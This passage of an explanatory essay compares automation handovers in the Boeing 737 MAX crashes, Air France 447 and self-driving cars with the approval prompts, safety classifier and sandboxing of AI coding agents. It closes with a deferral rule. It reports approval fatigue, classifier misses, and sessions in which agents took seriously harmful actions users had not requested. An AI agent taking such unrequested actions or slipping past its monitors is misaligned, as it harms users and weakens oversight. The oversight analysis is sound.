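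Under one part of that guidance, test pilots should wait at least 3 seconds before starting to recover from a fault. This delay makes the test more demanding, but it is not evidence that airline pilots will respond within 3 seconds.

### Too many alerts at once

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 was reading about 20 degrees higher than the right one. As the aircraft left the runway near Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall. Messages also showed that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. MCAS activated only after the pilots had retracted the flaps, when they were already dealing with what looked like an instrument problem.

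Boeing's simulator tests had included none of these alerts. An "AOA DISAGREE" message could have pointed to the sensor, but it did not work on this aircraft because the software displayed it only on those with an optional indicator.

The captain told the first officer to carry out the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed. The first officer took about four minutes to find the checklist, and the pilots could not complete it because it required steady flight. Meanwhile, an air traffic controller gave them eight heading changes.

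The captain pulled back on the column less than 2 seconds after MCAS first activated, but he did not recognise a runaway stabilizer or use the cut-out switches. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. He kept countering it until he handed control to the first officer, who did not trim enough. The force on the column rose to 103 pounds (47 kg), and the aircraft dived into the sea.

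| Flight | Gap between the sensors | What the pilots did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the previous flight | About 20° | Used the cut-out switches and trimmed by hand | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610 | About 20° | Countered MCAS repeatedly but did not use the switches | 189 people died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | About 59° | Apparently used the switches, then turned the motor back on | 157 people died |

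The previous crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. They took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, and a third pilot travelling in the cockpit warned them that the aircraft was diving. The captain then reported the disagreeing instruments but left out the shaking column and his use of the cut-out switches. The next crew apparently did not know what had happened.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, after the FAA had told pilots how to respond. Its crew discussed the cut-out switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. But MCAS had already put the aircraft out of trim, and the pilots had to keep pulling back on the controls to hold the nose up. About 32 seconds before impact, the electric trim motor was working again, probably because the crew had switched it back on to trim the aircraft, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

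Between the two crashes, the FAA estimated that 99 of 100 crews would follow its instructions and react within 10 seconds. It also projected up to 15 more fatal crashes over the model's life if Boeing did not fix the problem, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). If those 15 crashes came from the one crew in 100 that failed, there would be about 1,500 false activations. If only 90 of 100 crews succeeded, the same number of activations would lead to 150 crashes.

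### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at cruising altitude, which airline pilots rarely do, without a reliable airspeed reading. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

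Air France's autopilot announced that it had disconnected, whereas MCAS had given Lion Air's pilots no sign that it was acting. In a car, the Air France case would be an announced handover with a time budget of zero. According to the NTSB, French investigators concluded that a succession of failure messages did not help the crew quickly identify the blocked probes or find the right procedure.

UN Regulation 157 requires a Level 3 car to keep driving while it waits for the driver. The nearest equivalent in an aircraft would be an autopilot that holds the aircraft's angle and engine power steady while the pilots check their instruments. This would not work for every fault, but when it did, the pilots would not have to start flying the aircraft as soon as they learned that something was wrong.

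### What cars can borrow from aviation

Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and to act only once each time the angle gets too high. The new version also can't push the nose down harder than pilots can counter by pulling back. These changes reduce the need for pilots to diagnose a fault quickly, which seems a better remedy than telling them to react faster.

The NTSB asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a fault when they predict how pilots will respond. It also asked for validated methods for checking those predictions, and for aircraft that show pilots the most urgent action first.

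Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. For airliners with at least 30 seats, a provision now in the U.S. Code requires assumptions about pilots to be based on test data, analysis or other technical validation, and to reflect expert consensus on "realistic pilot response time". The act also required the FAA to review its requirements for flight-deck design, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*.

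The regulator's follow-up has been slower. FAA (2022) reported a committee's finding that safety assessments could better account for how people and machines interact. *System Safety Assessments*, a later FAA rule, standardises the criteria for these assessments, including for flight controls. Advisers quoted in FAA (2024) still saw an "urgent need" for evidence on how to design alerts, and expected the research to take several years.

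Manufacturers have also worked on testing. After reviewing the 737 MAX recommendations, an industry group listed pilot response time and the choice of representative pilots among its main topics (GAMA, 2023). The choice of pilots matters because a test pilot who knows that a fault is coming is a poor stand-in for an airline pilot. According to GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group*, the group published a method for predicting crew errors in 2024 and a guide to choosing pilots for tests in 2025.

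The 2020 law's requirement would be worth copying for cars, whose manufacturers commonly rely on expert judgement to rate how many drivers could handle a fault. Drivers have less training and much less time than pilots, and usually no colleague to help. In the 3 minutes and 40 seconds that the first Lion Air crew needed, a car at 120 km/h would travel more than 7 kilometres. But a driver's task is often simpler, because someone who sees a stopped car knows roughly what to do, while the pilots had to work out which of several alerts mattered.

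Communications of the ACM calls the habit of ignoring defects until people die "tombstone design" and urges carmakers not to repeat it.

### When software agents ask for approval

A software agent can pause to ask permission for an action, or hand the whole task back when it is stuck. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users to approve every file change and command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A user might get a hundred requests to approve a harmless test before the agent proposes deleting a database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

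Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent if only one request in 1,000 were dangerous. Users reject 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they engage more with larger decisions. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this doesn't show that they are good at catching errors.

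Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

The company gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews requests instead of the user. It blocked 937, or 89 per cent. The published totals imply this breakdown:

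| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The second row shows how little these testers would have added as a backup. The classifier missed 116 commands. At their average rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of those, but they caught 6, or 5 per cent. Drivers can also do worse than their average in the cases where the automation fails.

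I am cautious about applying these figures to everyday work. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from approving a bad command, though they knew someone was evaluating them. They also reviewed every request, and someone who saw only the few that a classifier had allowed but flagged as doubtful might check each one more carefully.

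Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Another model graded the harm, and users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so they may have used manual approval for riskier work, much as drivers switch off automation in difficult traffic.

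### Fewer requests and firmer limits

The simplest remedy for approval fatigue is to ask users to approve only the actions that matter. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default on several of its plans. In this mode, when a classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer one or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent returns to manual approval.

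That return is also a handover, because the user may have left the agent running for hours and must now judge a request without having followed the work. A useful request would therefore include the agent's goal, the changes it has already made and what could go wrong, as well as the next command.

Developers can also make actions reversible. If an agent edits a copy of a file, the user can review the result afterwards and discard it. This is a major advantage over cars and aircraft, because a late review can still prevent lasting harm. Claude Code's classifier now checks whether a command would erase unsaved changes to a project before letting it run. Some actions still can't be reliably undone, such as posting a secret online.

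For such actions, a limit that needs no reviewer is safer. Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, called "hard denies", even if the user asks. One example is sending private code to an outside site. But the classifier still has to recognise the action, whereas a sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer or from the internet, does not. An agent with no internet connection cannot upload the code, even if the classifier or the user approves it.

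Someone has to configure a sandbox for each new task, and many useful tasks need internet access. Users often remove protections that get in their way. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is reasonable if the reviews are rare and careful, but the experiment suggests that review should not be the only protection.

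### Learning to defer

A more systematic way to decide when to involve a human is "learning to defer". Developers train a model on past cases for which they know the right answer and what human experts decided. The model learns to estimate both its own chance of being right and the human's. If all mistakes are equally costly, it should pass on a case *x* when

*h*(*x*) − *c* > *m*(*x*)

Here *h*(*x*) is the human's chance of being right, *m*(*x*) is the model's, and *c* is the cost of asking, as a fraction of the cost of a mistake. This differs from asking for help whenever the model is unsure, because there is no point in passing on a blurred image that is even harder for the human than for the model.

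The rule can make things worse if developers measured *h* under better conditions than those at the handover. In an invented example with 1,000 cases and no penalty for asking a person, the model is right on 98 per cent of the 800 easy cases and 80 per cent of the 200 hard ones. In tests, rested experts with plenty of time were right on 95 per cent of both kinds. Under the rule, the model therefore handles the easy cases and hands the hard ones to a person.

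| Who decides the hard cases | Accuracy on hard cases | Mistakes in all 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 80% | 56 |
| Experts, under test conditions | 95% | 26 |
| Experts, interrupted and given a few seconds | 60% | 96 |

The rule was supposed to cut mistakes by more than half, but in use it raises them by about 70 per cent. It adds mistakes whenever the model is less accurate than the human was in the test but more accurate than the human is at the handover. In this example, deferring helps only if the interrupted experts are right more than 80 per cent of the time.

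Boeing made much the same mistake when it tested pilots' responses without the alerts that a real fault would produce. Correcting the estimate of reviewers' performance once may not be enough, because the deferral rule also affects how well they perform. Reviewers get tired if the model defers constantly and out of practice if it defers once a month. The rule also doesn't help when the model is confidently wrong, because then the model doesn't defer.

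Developers should therefore measure human accuracy at actual handovers and repeat the measurement as the system changes. With software, they can plant harmless test cases among ordinary requests, as Anthropic did in its experiment.
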